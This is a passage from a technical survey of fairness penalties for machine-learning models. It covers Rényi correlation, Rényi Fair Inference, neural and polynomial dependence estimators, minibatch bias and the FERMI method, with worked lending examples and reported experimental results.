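When labels and groups are both discrete, an adversary is not needed. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, aims at equalised odds by computing mutual information directly, in effect applying the prejudice remover's formula within each true label. In experiments on the Bank dataset, with about 45,000 records, this gave a smooth trade-off curve, while adversarial debiasing lost predictive performance even when the penalty was weak. Xu also notes that adversaries tend to underestimate dependence, which follows from the Kullback–Leibler term. But the direct method, like the prejudice remover, misses dependence when groups' scores differ only in spread.

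*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) also reports unstable results for adversarial debiasing on the Adult data. Accuracy was 81.6% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the parity gap was 16.3 points with a standard deviation of 7.5. A penalty based on the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, reached 83.0% accuracy with a gap of 2.1 points, and both standard deviations were below 1 point. The adversary may have been poorly tuned, since the comparison comes from the developers of the rival penalty and a gap of 16 points is close to what ordinary models have on this dataset. The variation is still a practical concern, because someone who trains only one model can't know whether its results are better or worse than is typical for the method.

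The method nevertheless remains in use. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on fairness methods, lists an implementation for yes-or-no decisions on tabular data in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) moves the adversarial training into a separate model that adjusts the predictions of a finished one, for cases where the original cannot be retrained. *FairITR* (2026) applies the method to rules that choose medical or other treatments for individuals. Its adversary takes the hidden layer as its input rather than the output, and the paper proves that treatment decisions are independent of the sensitive attribute at the global optimum of the adversarial game. As with the earlier guarantees, training is not guaranteed to reach that optimum.

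## Rényi correlation as the penalty

A neural adversary learns in small steps, so its estimate of dependence can lag behind changes in the model. If dependence is measured by the Rényi correlation, and decisions and groups take only a few values, a formula gives the best possible adversary at every step. Hermann Hirschfeld (1935), Hans Gebelein (1941) and Alfréd Rényi (1959) developed this measure.

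### The largest correlation between any two functions

Ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships. Rényi correlation allows any transformation of each variable first, and takes the highest correlation that results:

$$\rho_R(U,V)=\sup_{f,g}\,E[f(U)\,g(V)],\qquad E[f]=E[g]=0,\quad E[f^2]=E[g^2]=1$$

The supremum, sup, is the largest value the expectation can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Under the conditions, f(U) and g(V) each have mean 0 and variance 1, so the expectation is their correlation.

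The Rényi correlation is zero exactly when U and V are independent. If they are independent, so are f(U) and g(V), and every such correlation is zero. For the converse, suppose the Rényi correlation is zero. Take any set of outputs, such as scores above 0.7, and any group defined by V, such as people over 60. Let f(U) be 1 when the output is in the set and 0 otherwise, and let g(V) be 1 when the person is in the group and 0 otherwise. Then f(U) and g(V) are uncorrelated, so the share of people who meet both conditions is the product of the shares who meet each one. Since this holds for every such set and group, U and V are independent.

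Rényi correlation lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on units, while HSIC has neither property. Measuring age in months instead of years, or replacing income by its logarithm, doesn't change the Rényi correlation, because f and g can undo the change.

However, the Rényi correlation is a supremum, so it measures the worst case. Suppose an insurer charges customers aged exactly 70, who are 1% of its customers, a unique price, and sets all other prices without regard to age. The Rényi correlation is 1 because the unique price identifies these customers perfectly, but the mutual information is only 0.056 nats. A builder who wants to protect small groups may welcome this sensitivity, but a value near 1 doesn't mean that most people's prices depend on age.

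### Computing it from a table

For variables with finitely many values, Hans Witsenhausen proved in 1975 that the Rényi correlation is the second largest singular value of the matrix with entries

$$q_{ij}=\frac{P(\hat Y=i,\,S=j)}{\sqrt{P(\hat Y=i)\,P(S=j)}}$$

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. They appear here because multiplying each value of f by the square root of that outcome's probability, and doing the same for g, gives two vectors of length 1, u and v, and turns E[fg] into uᵀQv. Without the zero-mean conditions, E[fg] would be largest when f and g are constant, which gives a singular value of 1. The conditions make u and v perpendicular to the vectors for those constant functions, so the maximum is the second-largest singular value.

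For the lender who accepts 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the matrix is

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.559 | 0.335 |
| Refused | 0.456 | 0.639 |

Its singular values are 1 and 0.204, and the second equals the ordinary correlation found earlier. When both variables have only two values, the zero-mean and unit-variance conditions leave one function of each to search over, apart from its sign. Rényi correlation can therefore exceed ordinary correlation only if the decision or the attribute has more than two values.

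The squares of all the singular values after the first add up to the chi-squared divergence, or ERMI. Suppose a lender has three loan products and three equally large groups of customers. Each group is matched with a different product, which it gets half the time, and it gets each of the other two a quarter of the time. The singular values are 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The squared Rényi correlation is 0.0625 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.125, because the Rényi correlation measures only the strongest pattern of dependence and the divergence includes both.

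Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, prove a simpler formula for two groups. Let S̃ be ½ for members of A and −½ for members of B. Then

$$\rho_R^2=1-\frac{\gamma}{P(S=A)\,P(S=B)},\qquad \gamma=\min_{w}\,E\big[(w_{\hat Y}-\tilde S)^2\big]$$

Here w has one number for each possible decision, and γ is the smallest squared error in guessing the group from the decision. The best number for a decision is the share of A among people who receive it, minus ½. This is 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125 for accepted applicants and 0.417 − 0.5 = −0.083 for refused ones. These give γ = 0.2396, so the squared correlation is 1 − 0.2396/0.25 = 0.0417 and the correlation is 0.204 again.

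### Rényi Fair Inference

Baharlouei and colleagues minimise the average loss plus λ times the squared Rényi correlation between the decision and S. Since the correlation is itself a maximum, training is a game like adversarial debiasing, in which the model minimises this objective and a second player maximises it over f and g.

With several groups, the algorithm begins each training step by computing the matrix Q from the model's predicted probabilities. It then computes Q's second singular vector, which is the second player's best move, and holds it fixed while updating θ with one gradient descent step on the objective.

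With two groups the second player needs only w. Let F_i(x) be the model's probability for outcome i, and let t_n be 1 if person n belongs to A and −1 if B. After dropping constants, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_w\;\frac1N\sum_{n}\Big[\ell(x_n,y_n;\theta)+\lambda\sum_i\big(w_i t_n-w_i^2\big)F_i(x_n)\Big]$$

and the best response is

$$w_i=\frac{\sum_n t_n F_i(x_n)}{2\sum_n F_i(x_n)}$$

For the lender's accepted applicants this is (50 − 30)/(2 × 80) = 0.125, and for the refused ones (50 − 70)/(2 × 120) = −0.083, as before. Adding ½ to each gives 0.625 and 0.417, the probabilities that the perfect adversary assigned in the earlier example. This adversary is always up to date because the formula recalculates it from scratch at each step.

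With w fixed at those values, raising a person's acceptance probability raises their term by 0.200λ per unit if they are in A and lowers it by 0.217λ per unit if they are in B. The model therefore moves the two groups' scores in opposite directions, much as the ideal penalised rule moves their thresholds. The two amounts differ slightly because the lender accepts only 40% of applicants, and the penalty also falls as the overall acceptance rate moves towards one half.

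Dropping the constants changes the scale of λ, so anyone switching between the squared correlation and this formula has to convert the weight. A weight of 1 on the squared correlation corresponds to 4 in this formula when the groups are equal in size, and to 21 when one of them makes up 5% of the records.

#### What the convergence rates mean

Baharlouei and colleagues prove that the algorithm for several groups reaches an ε-stationary point, where the slope of the objective is at most ε, in a number of steps proportional to ε⁻⁴. The two-group algorithm takes a number proportional to ε⁻². Cutting ε to a tenth therefore takes up to 10,000 times as many steps with several groups, but 100 times as many with two. The two-group rate is the best possible for non-convex training in general, so with two groups the penalty doesn't worsen the order of the step count.

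The two-group case is faster because w has a single best value that changes smoothly with θ, so alternating between w and θ is the same as ordinary gradient descent on the penalised objective. This requires the total predicted probability of every outcome to stay above zero, since otherwise the formula for w divides by zero. With more groups, the second and third singular values can tie, as in the example of the three loan products. The best vector can then jump, which creates kinks in the objective, so the theorem is stated in terms of the slope of a smoothed version.

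These guarantees are stronger than those for adversarial debiasing with neural networks, but a stationary point may be a poor local minimum or a saddle point. Reaching one also does not imply parity, because the penalty is squared and the model may still have a gap at any finite λ. Both theorems also assume that each step uses all the training records.

#### Predicted probabilities and actual decisions

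Rényi correlation is zero only when the variable put into the formula is independent of the sensitive attribute. Baharlouei and colleagues use the predicted probabilities F, so the penalty in effect measures the dependence of a decision made at random with those probabilities. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, this penalty is zero whenever both groups have the same average probability, so, like the prejudice remover, it can miss unequal decisions.

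Computing the Rényi correlation of the score itself would avoid this, but the score is continuous and needs one of the estimators described below.

#### Several attributes and other criteria

To protect two attributes at once, Baharlouei and colleagues treat each combination of their values as a separate group. In the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering, the Rényi correlation is 0.408 for the four combined groups and zero for sex or ethnicity alone.

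For equalised odds, the penalty is the sum of the squared correlations within each true label. Unlike the weighted average in the general objective, this sum gives a label that applies to 5% of people the same weight as one that applies to 95%.

### Experiments on Adult, Bank and German Credit

The first experiment used logistic regression on the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute and equal opportunity as the criterion. As Baharlouei and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1,000, the gap in true positive rates approached zero, and the training and test errors rose slightly. At a given gap, their model was more accurate than four alternatives, including Hardt and colleagues' adjustment after training and the penalties of Zafar and Donini.

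They then switched to demographic parity and compared three penalties: Rényi correlation, Pearson (ordinary) correlation and HSIC. They measured fairness by the ratio of acceptance rates. The Bank data come from a Portuguese bank, and the task is to predict whether a client will take out a term deposit, with marital status as the sensitive attribute. Without a penalty, the ratio on Bank was 0.71. On both Bank and Adult, the Rényi penalty lost less accuracy than the others, especially at high levels of fairness. With the Pearson and HSIC penalties, increasing λ beyond some point usually no longer improved the ratio.

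The two competing methods stalled more severely with two sensitive attributes. On Adult with sex and race, and on German Credit with sex and marital status, neither could reduce the largest gap between subgroups below a certain level.

Baharlouei and colleagues explain this by nonlinear dependence that Pearson correlation and HSIC miss. The explanation is plausible for combined attributes, where separate penalties on sex and race can miss a pattern like that of the four subgroups. It can't fully explain the case of one yes-or-no attribute, because a yes-or-no decision's Rényi and Pearson correlations with that attribute are equal in size. A more likely cause is that the penalties act on different quantities. Zafar's method decorrelates the group from the model's raw score, and Lohaus and colleagues showed that this correlation can track the gap poorly. The HSIC result also applies only to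 simple kernels, not to Gaussian ones.

The German Credit results are weak evidence because the test set has only 200 customers. A difference of one percentage point in accuracy amounts to two correct predictions.

The clearest figures come from a small neural network on Adult, with 12 hidden units:

| Training | Ratio of acceptance rates | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.31 | 85.3% | 731 seconds |
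| Rényi penalty | 0.80 | 83.3% | 915 seconds |

The penalty brought the ratio just above the four-fifths threshold for two points of accuracy and 25% more training time.

The same idea works for clustering, where the aim is for each cluster to have the same mix of groups. K-means clustering assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. Baharlouei and colleagues subtract λ(w_k − s)² from the squared distance, where w_k is the share of one group in cluster k and s is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others. This steers points towards clusters where their own group is scarce. The algorithm has to update the shares after every assignment, because otherwise two groups can swap clusters forever. With 14 clusters on the Adult and Bank datasets, the shares drew much closer together with little extra clustering loss for λ up to 0.005. Equalising them completely required a λ of at least 1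 and raised the loss drastically.

### Using more than the strongest pattern

A penalty on the second singular value alone ignores weaker patterns until they become the strongest. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, use several singular values at once. For data in which every feature is categorical, they look for functions of the features that correlate strongly with the label and weakly with the sensitive attribute. Let B_Y be the normalised probability table for label and features, and B_S the one for sensitive attribute and features. The best functions come from the leading eigenvectors of

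$$B_Y^\top B_Y-\lambda\,B_S^\top B_S$$

This takes one matrix computation for each λ and no gradient descent, so tracing a trade-off curve takes little compute. The table needs a column for every combination of feature values, which restricts the method to a few coarse features. On Adult, Lee, Bu and colleagues used only age (in decades) and years of education. They report that the trade-off curve was smooth and that their method ran at least ten times faster than an established method that transforms the data before training. Their method was also more accurate than the established one on Adult and about as accurate on COMPAS.

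For equalised odds they penalise dependence on the attribute and the label together. In terms of mutual information, the objective to maximise becomes

$$(1-\lambda)\,I(f(X);Y)-\lambda\,I(f(X);S\mid Y)$$

so λ has to stay below 1, or the model would have no reason to predict the label. The range of trade-offs was narrower than under demographic parity. On Adult the method still outperformed adversarial debiasing.

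### Continuous attributes and outputs

Age, income and insurance premiums take too many values for a small table. Cutting age into bands makes the result depend on where the cuts fall, and puts people just either side of a cut in different groups. Without bands, f and g range over infinitely many functions, and nobody can compute the supremum exactly from data.

#### Estimating the density

Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, replace the correlation with a differentiable upper bound. They estimate the joint density of output and attribute by kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump on each record. They then calculate the chi-squared divergence from the density on a grid of points. This divergence is the sum of all the squared singular values after the first, so it is never less than the squared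 Rényi correlation, and driving it to zero also drives the correlation to zero.

The bound can be loose when dependence is strong. If output and attribute are jointly normal with correlation r, the Rényi correlation is |r|, while the chi-squared divergence is r²/(1 − r²). At r = 0.5 the squared correlation is 0.25 and the bound is 0.33, but at r = 0.9 they are 0.81 and 4.26. With the same λ, a penalty on the bound is therefore much stronger at the start of training than a penalty on the correlation.

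The estimate also depends on the width of the bumps and the spacing of the grid. The computing time grows with the number of grid points times the number of records, and rises steeply if the attribute has several dimensions. Lee, Antonio and colleagues, who proposed the distance-covariance penalties for mixed attributes, say they sought an alternative partly because this method is limited to one protected attribute.

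#### Two neural networks in place of f and g

Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features*, use one neural network for f and another for g. At each step they take a batch of records, rescale the two networks' outputs to mean 0 and variance 1, and adjust both networks' weights to raise the average product of the outputs. They then update the predictor to lower its loss plus λ times that average.

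They illustrate the method with a fictional home insurer. The cost of a policy depends on the surface area and age of the building, but surface area depends on the policyholder's age: it is greatest at 40 and falls off on both sides. Age and surface area have no linear correlation, and a covariance penalty would see nothing wrong with the prices. The neural penalty gave these results:

| λ | Estimated Rényi correlation of price and age | Mean squared error |
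|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1,229 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 1,476 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 1,861 |
| 125 | 0.05 | 1,938 |

At λ = 50, the correlation had fallen by more than half and the error had risen by 20%. At λ = 125, the error was 58% higher than without the penalty, and the average price was almost the same at every age, about 226 euros.

Rényi correlation benefits from transforming both the output and the attribute, as well as from using flexible functions. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, 2020) compares it with an adversary that predicts the attribute from the output by least squares, and so learns only the average attribute at each output. For the earlier lender who accepts exactly the applicants aged 35 to 55, that average is 45 whatever the decision, so the adversary finds no dependence. Rényi correlation detects the dependence because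 g can transform age into distance from 45. An adversary trained to predict the whole distribution of ages, as in the mutual-information version of adversarial debiasing, would also detect it.

Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues moved the penalty from the output to a hidden layer, which lets the networks handle an attribute with several dimensions. In one test, they coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour indicated the digit in training but not in testing. With the strongest colour bias, the model classified 47.6% of test images correctly after ordinary training, 57.1% with the penalty on the output, and 73.0% with the penalty on the hidden layer. The penalty improved accuracy here because the dependence it removed was misleading on the test images.

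On COMPAS with a continuous sensitive attribute, the hidden-layer penalty reduced accuracy from 68.7% to 60.2% and the estimated correlation from 0.36 to 0.06. The output penalty reduced them to 59.7% and 0.15. But penalising an earlier stage is not always better. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) argues that making the data independent of the attribute can reduce their usefulness more than fair predictions require, because it removes information that might never have affected the prediction.

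#### Relaxing the conditions

For continuous data, Lee, Bu and colleagues also train neural networks for f and g, but replace the requirement of unit variance with a second term. For a single pair of functions, the quantity they maximise is

$$E[f(U)\,g(V)]-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(f(U))\,\mathrm{Var}(g(V))$$

Its maximum is half the squared Rényi correlation. For the lender's table that would be 0.0208, almost the same as the mutual information of 0.0210.

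They compared their method with the density method on Communities and Crime, a dataset for predicting the rate of violent crime in American communities, with the percentage of black residents as the sensitive attribute. Their method was about five times faster. It did no better when they measured unfairness with the density-based estimate of Rényi correlation, and modestly better when they measured it with mutual information. In another test, they corrected a finished model with five training steps on just ten communities. Their method did better on both measures in that test, which may help when few records include the sensitive attribute.

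#### Polynomials

*Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (Giuliani and Lombardi, 2025) restricts f and g to polynomials of a chosen degree. The best polynomials solve a least-squares problem with one constraint on the variance, so the same data always give the same answer, and the builder can read off the coefficients. A faster version transforms only one variable at a time and keeps the larger of the two correlations.

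Raising the degree never lowers the estimate. For the lender who accepts applicants aged 35 to 55, a straight line in age gives a correlation of 0, degree 2 gives 0.77, and degree 5 gives 0.91, while the true value is 1. Few real relationships change this abruptly. On three benchmark datasets, Giuliani and Lombardi found that degrees above about 3 added little.

### How far to trust the estimates

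An estimate is too low if the family of functions is too simple, and too high if the family is so flexible for the number of records that the functions fit chance patterns in the sample. In the extreme case, where no two people have the same output, some function maps each person's output to that person's age, so the sample correlation is 1 even if output and age are unrelated.

Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki considered only underestimation when they tested their neural estimator. They generated 500 pairs from each of four curved relationships with varying noise, and the neural estimate was always the highest. They took this as a sign of accuracy because an estimate from a limited family of networks can't exceed the highest correlation obtainable on the sample. However, it can exceed the correlation in the population. Giuliani and Lombardi generated data from known relationships, for which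 they could compute the correlation under the ideal transformations. On points scattered around a circle, the neural estimate was too high, and the learned functions gave a much lower correlation on new points from the same circle. The density estimate was often too low. The degree-5 polynomial estimate was close to the ideal value except for one rapidly oscillating curve, which needed a higher degree.

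The consistency theorem of Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues guarantees that some network gives an estimate within any chosen tolerance once there are enough records, but it doesn't specify how many are enough. *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis* (2026) reports a test on two independent variables with between 100 and 10,000 samples. The estimate from a related neural estimator with 2,000 outputs at first rose as the sample grew, and only later fell towards the value that indicates independence.

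The disagreement is large on real data too. The next table shows test results from Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki under demographic parity, averaged over five runs. The Census task is to predict child poverty in a district, with the percentage of women as the sensitive attribute. For the last column, the test records are sorted by the attribute into 50 equal groups, and the column gives the average distance between a group's mean prediction and the overall mean.

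| Data | Penalty | Squared error | Neural estimate | Density estimate | Distance between group means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | None | 0.274 | 0.212 | 0.181 | 0.059 |
| Census | Neural Rényi | 0.526 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| Census | Density (Mary) | 0.541 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| Census | Mutual information | 0.537 | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| Crime | None | 0.384 | 0.732 | 0.525 | 0.353 |
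| Crime | Neural Rényi | 0.781 | 0.356 | 0.097 | 0.039 |
| Crime | Density (Mary) | 0.778 | 0.371 | 0.115 | 0.064 |
| Crime | Mutual information | 0.782 | 0.395 | 0.110 | 0.136 |

For the same predictions on the Crime data, the neural estimate of the remaining correlation is 0.36 and the density estimate is 0.10. A regulator who set a limit of 0.2 would pass or fail the model depending on which estimate was used. The differences between the three penalties are much smaller than the gap between these estimates, and many are within the variation between runs. The density method varied most on Crime, where its squared error had a standard deviation of 0.103, compared with 0.016 for the neural method. All three penalties roughly doubled the error on both datasets.

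Giuliani and Lombardi compared the neural and polynomial penalties by setting a limit on the correlation and adjusting λ automatically during training. The limits were 0.4 for Census (with income as the attribute), 0.3 for Communities and Crime, and 0.2 for Adult (with age as the attribute). They scored the models by the share of variance explained on the first two datasets and by the area under the ROC curve on Adult, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

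| Data | Penalty | Validation score | Correlation in training | Correlation in validation | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | None | 0.69 | | | 32 |
| Census | Polynomial | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 70 |
| Census | Fast polynomial | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 38 |
| Census | Neural | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 88 |
| Crime | None | 0.52 | | | 6 |
| Crime | Polynomial | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 39 |
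| Crime | Fast polynomial | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 12 |
| Crime | Neural | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 60 |
| Adult | None | 0.91 | | | 15 |
| Adult | Polynomial | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 57 |
| Adult | Fast polynomial | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 22 |
| Adult | Neural | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 73 |

The scores barely differ between penalties, so the reasons to prefer polynomials are speed and repeatability. The fast version added 6 to 7 seconds to each run, while the neural penalty added more than 50 seconds. Each method's correlation is computed with its own estimator, so the levels aren't strictly comparable across rows. Within rows, the results on Crime, the smallest of the three datasets with 1,994 communities, show that every method kept to the limit in training but exceeded it in validation. The neural penalty exceeded it by the most.

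The fast polynomial version is therefore a sensible first choice for one continuous attribute when either variable is roughly a function of the other. It fails on patterns like the circle, where neither is. The full polynomial version handles these patterns but takes longer. Neural estimators suit large datasets and attributes with several dimensions.

Whichever estimator the builder trains with, dependence can be measured more reliably on fresh records. The builder can fit f and g on one half of a held-out set, freeze them, and compute their ordinary correlation on the other half. The Rényi correlation is the largest correlation over all pairs of functions, so no fixed pair can exceed it in the population. Apart from sampling error, the result is a lower bound on the true dependence, and overfitting can't inflate it.

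## Training on small batches

Rényi Fair Inference computes its adversary from a formula that uses every training record at every step. This works for a logistic regression on the Adult records, but a large neural network would need too much memory. Engineers therefore train large networks by stochastic gradient descent, in which each update uses a minibatch, a small random sample of the records. The loss on a minibatch equals, on average, the loss on the full training set, but most dependence penalties computed on a minibatch are too high on average.

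### Why small batches exaggerate dependence

A batch's average loss may be above or below the average over all records, but its expected value equals that overall average, and the expected value of its gradient equals the overall gradient. The errors cancel over many updates. This works even with one record per batch, because the average loss is a sum with one term per record.

A squared gap is not a sum of that kind. Suppose both groups have an acceptance rate of one half, so the true gap is zero, and a batch contains two people from each group:

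| Difference in number accepted | Estimated gap | Squared gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |

The squared gap averages 0.25, which is what a real gap of 50 percentage points would give. Chance differences in favour of A and of B cancel in the signed gap, but squaring makes them all positive. In general, with n_A and n_B people from the two groups,

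$$E\big[\widehat{\text{gap}}^2\big]=\text{gap}^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B}$$

where σ² is the variance of the model's outputs within a group. If the extra terms were constant they would do no harm, since training only follows slopes. But they depend on the model. If half of each group gets a probability of 0.9 and half gets 0.1, a batch with four people from each group adds 0.08 to the squared gap, twice the lender's real 0.04. The model can reduce this amount by giving everyone in a group nearly the same probability, which costs accuracy and does nothing for parity.

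Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, prove that the upward bias exists at any sample size for a wide family of distances between two groups' scores. The signed covariance penalty does not have this bias. It averages (s − π_A) f(x) over people, so a single person gives an unbiased estimate if the builder computes π_A from the full data. Estimates of its square or absolute value are still biased.

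A simple correction for the squared gap is to estimate the two variance terms from the batch and subtract them. The batch then needs at least two people from each group, and the corrected value is sometimes negative. Rychener and colleagues derive unbiased gradients for two more general penalties. One is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel distance whose simplest case is the squared difference in mean scores. The other is the squared distance between the groups' cumulative score distributions. Their way of drawing batches biases the average loss, so they correct that too. They report better trade-offs than rival methods, sometimes with training that is orders of magnitude faster, but they treat only two groups.

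### What ERMI measures and bounds

Lowy and colleagues chose a penalty that allows unbiased updates with any number of groups. Exponential Rényi mutual information, or ERMI, is the chi-squared divergence from the earlier comparison of measures. With p_jr for the share of people who receive decision j and belong to group r, it is

$$\text{ERMI}=\sum_{j,r}\frac{p_{jr}^2}{p_j\,p_r}-1$$

For the lender's table this is 0.3125 + 0.2083 + 0.1125 + 0.4083 − 1 = 0.0417.

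ERMI is the sum of the squared singular values after the first. When the decision or the attribute has only two values, there is only one such singular value, so ERMI equals the squared Rényi correlation. For the lender, this is 0.204² = 0.0417. With more values on both sides, ERMI can be larger than the squared correlation but never smaller. Lowy and colleagues leave out the square when they state this inequality, which, taken literally, would cap the lender's correlation at 0.042, a fifth of its actual value. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* states the inequality correctly.

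A low ERMI guarantees low values of several other measures:

| Measure | Lender's value | Upper limit from ERMI |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.021 | ERMI = 0.042 |
| Ordinary and Rényi correlation | 0.204 | √ERMI = 0.204 |
| Sum of differences from independence, Σ\|p_jr − p_j p_r\| | 0.20 | √ERMI = 0.204 |
| Largest difference between a group's rate and the overall rate | 0.10 | √ERMI ÷ smallest group's share = 0.408 |

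The same limits hold within each true label, so they also apply to equalised odds and equal opportunity. The last limit is weak for small groups. If one group makes up 5% of people, an ERMI of 0.0025 gives a limit of 1, which rules out nothing. The exact formula for two groups shows that the difference can't exceed about 0.11.

ERMI computed from a batch has the same upward bias as the squared gap. When decisions and groups are independent, its average in a batch of n people is (m − 1)(k − 1)/(n − 1), for m possible decisions and k groups. In a batch of 25 people with two possible decisions and two groups, the average is 1/24 = 0.0417, the same as the lender's real value. With four subgroups, the average is three times as large.

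### Turning the penalty into a sum over people

The bias comes from squaring p_jr and dividing by p_j, both of which a batch estimates with error. FERMI, the training method of Lowy and colleagues, removes both operations with an identity that holds for any positive b:

$$\frac{a^2}{b}=\max_w\,\big(2wa-w^2b\big),\qquad\text{reached at }w=\frac ab$$

Applying it to every cell, with a = p_jr/√p_r and b = p_j, gives

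$$\text{ERMI}=\max_W\;\sum_{j,r}\left(\frac{2W_{rj}\,p_{jr}}{\sqrt{p_r}}-W_{rj}^2\,p_j\right)-1$$

W is a small table of numbers with one row per group and one column per decision. The group shares p_r don't depend on the model, so the program computes them once from all the records. Everything else is now linear in averages over people. For a fixed W, the penalty is the average of one term per person:

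$$\psi_i(\theta,W)=\sum_j F_j(x_i)\left(\frac{2W_{s_i j}}{\sqrt{p_{s_i}}}-\sum_r W_{rj}^2\right)-1$$

F_j(x_i) is the model's probability for decision j. With the best W for the lender's table, the term is 0.44 for accepted members of A, −0.56 for accepted members of B, −0.36 for refused members of A and 0.31 for refused members of B. The average of these values, weighted by the four shares, is 0.0417.

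FERMI starts with W at zero and repeats three operations:

1. Draw a minibatch of any size.
2. Move θ a small step down the slope of the batch average of ℓ + λψ.
3. Move W a small step up the slope of the batch average of λψ.

The step for W has a simple form. Each entry changes by

$$2\lambda\eta_W\times\text{batch average of }\;F_j(x_i)\left(\frac{\mathbf 1[s_i=r]}{\sqrt{p_r}}-W_{rj}\right)$$

where η_W is the step size and the indicator is 1 if person i belongs to group r. An entry therefore rises when members of its group receive the decision and falls when others do. It settles at the group's share among people who receive that decision, divided by √p_r. So W contains the same information as the perfect adversary's guesses, but FERMI learns it gradually instead of recalculating it from a noisy batch.

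f-FERM uses a similar method to train with other f-divergences, and *Task-tailored Pre-processing* describes a version for continuous variables that replaces the table W with a function of the output and the attribute.

### The convergence theorem

Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI reaches an ε-stationary point of the penalised objective with any batch size from one record to all of them. The number of single-record gradients grows as ε⁻⁵, so cutting ε to a tenth can take 100,000 times as many. Batches whose size grows as ε⁻² reduce this growth to ε⁻⁴. With all the records in every batch, the number of steps grows as ε⁻².

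The theorem assumes that the loss and the predicted probabilities change smoothly with θ, that every group appears in the data, and that the average predicted probability of every decision stays above some positive number throughout training. The last condition is needed because each column of W updates at a speed proportional to the share of people who receive that decision. If a model accepts one applicant in a thousand, the column for acceptances updates very slowly and can become out of date. Without this condition, the method still converges, but at the slower rate of ε⁻⁸.

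Adversarial debiasing with a neural network has no comparable guarantee, because a neural adversary can get stuck before it reaches the best one. For a fixed model, FERMI's penalty has a single peak in W, so gradient ascent on W leads to the best adversary. The small-batch gradients for both the model and W are also unbiased at the current W, though that W may not yet be the best adversary for the current model.

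A second theorem shows that FERMI also approaches a stationary point of the objective for the population the records came from, if the program uses each record only once and there are enough independent records. The theorem doesn't specify how many records are enough. A large λ slows convergence.

### Experiments with FERMI

The main experiments used logistic regression on the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. For comparison, Lowy and colleagues included a deliberately crude method, the *naive baseline*. It takes an ordinary model and, with probability p, replaces each prediction with the majority label, which is low income on Adult. Raising p from 0 to 1 shrinks the parity gap in proportion to 1 − p and lowers accuracy linearly from about 85% to about 75%, so halving the gap lowers accuracy by about five points. A method improves on this baseline only if it loses less accuracy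 for the same reduction in the gap.

With batches of 1 to 64 people, FERMI had a better trade-off curve than three rivals, including Rényi Fair Inference and the density-based penalty of Mary and others. At batch size 1, none of the rivals beat the naive baseline. For a penalty computed only from the current batch, this is because one person belongs to one group, so the penalty is zero whatever the model predicts. FERMI with four people per batch did almost as well as with the full data. *Dr. FERMI* (2023), which develops a version for data that change after training, repeated the comparison on Adult with batches of 2 and 8. FERMI again performed well, while the other earlier methods did worse than they had with full batches.

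FERMI also outperformed the other methods when every method used all the records at once. Lowy and colleagues attribute this to how they estimate the objective, but that can't explain the advantage over Rényi Fair Inference. With two groups and two decisions, both methods penalise the same function of the predicted probabilities, apart from the scale of λ. The difference must come from step sizes, stopping times or tuning.

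Other experiments varied the model and the number of groups:

- **Toxic comments.** A neural network flagged toxic online comments, and the aim was equal false positive rates for comments about Christians and comments about Muslims or Jews. With 128 comments per batch, FERMI and MinDiff, a kernel-based penalty, performed about equally. With 16, FERMI was better.
- **Many attributes.** On Communities and Crime, Lowy and colleagues used up to 18 yes-or-no attributes at once, which allows 262,144 combinations, far more than there are communities. FERMI had the lowest test error at each level of unfairness, and its lead grew with the number of attributes. The bias formula predicts this, since it grows with the number of groups.
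- **Coloured digits.** Colour revealed the digit in training, while the test images were black and white. Test error was about 80% without a penalty and about 30% with FERMI. With 64 images per batch, FERMI beat every rival, even those using more than 1,000.

In another test on Adult, Lowy and colleagues hid 90% of the sex labels at random, leaving about 3,000 for the penalty. FERMI did only slightly worse than with all the labels, while competing methods barely beat the naive baseline. They suspect that unbiased gradients made the difference. That is plausible for small batches, since a batch of 64 would have only about six people of known sex. If the competing methods used all 3,000 labelled records at once, the bias would be negligible and something else must have caused their poor results. The test is also weak evidence about people who choose not to state their sex or race, because their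 labels are not missing at random.

FERMI needs a sensitive attribute with a limited number of values. Like Rényi Fair Inference, it uses predicted probabilities, so it can miss unequal decisions. Lowy and colleagues suggest starting with a λ of about 10.

### Larger batches, balanced batches and running averages

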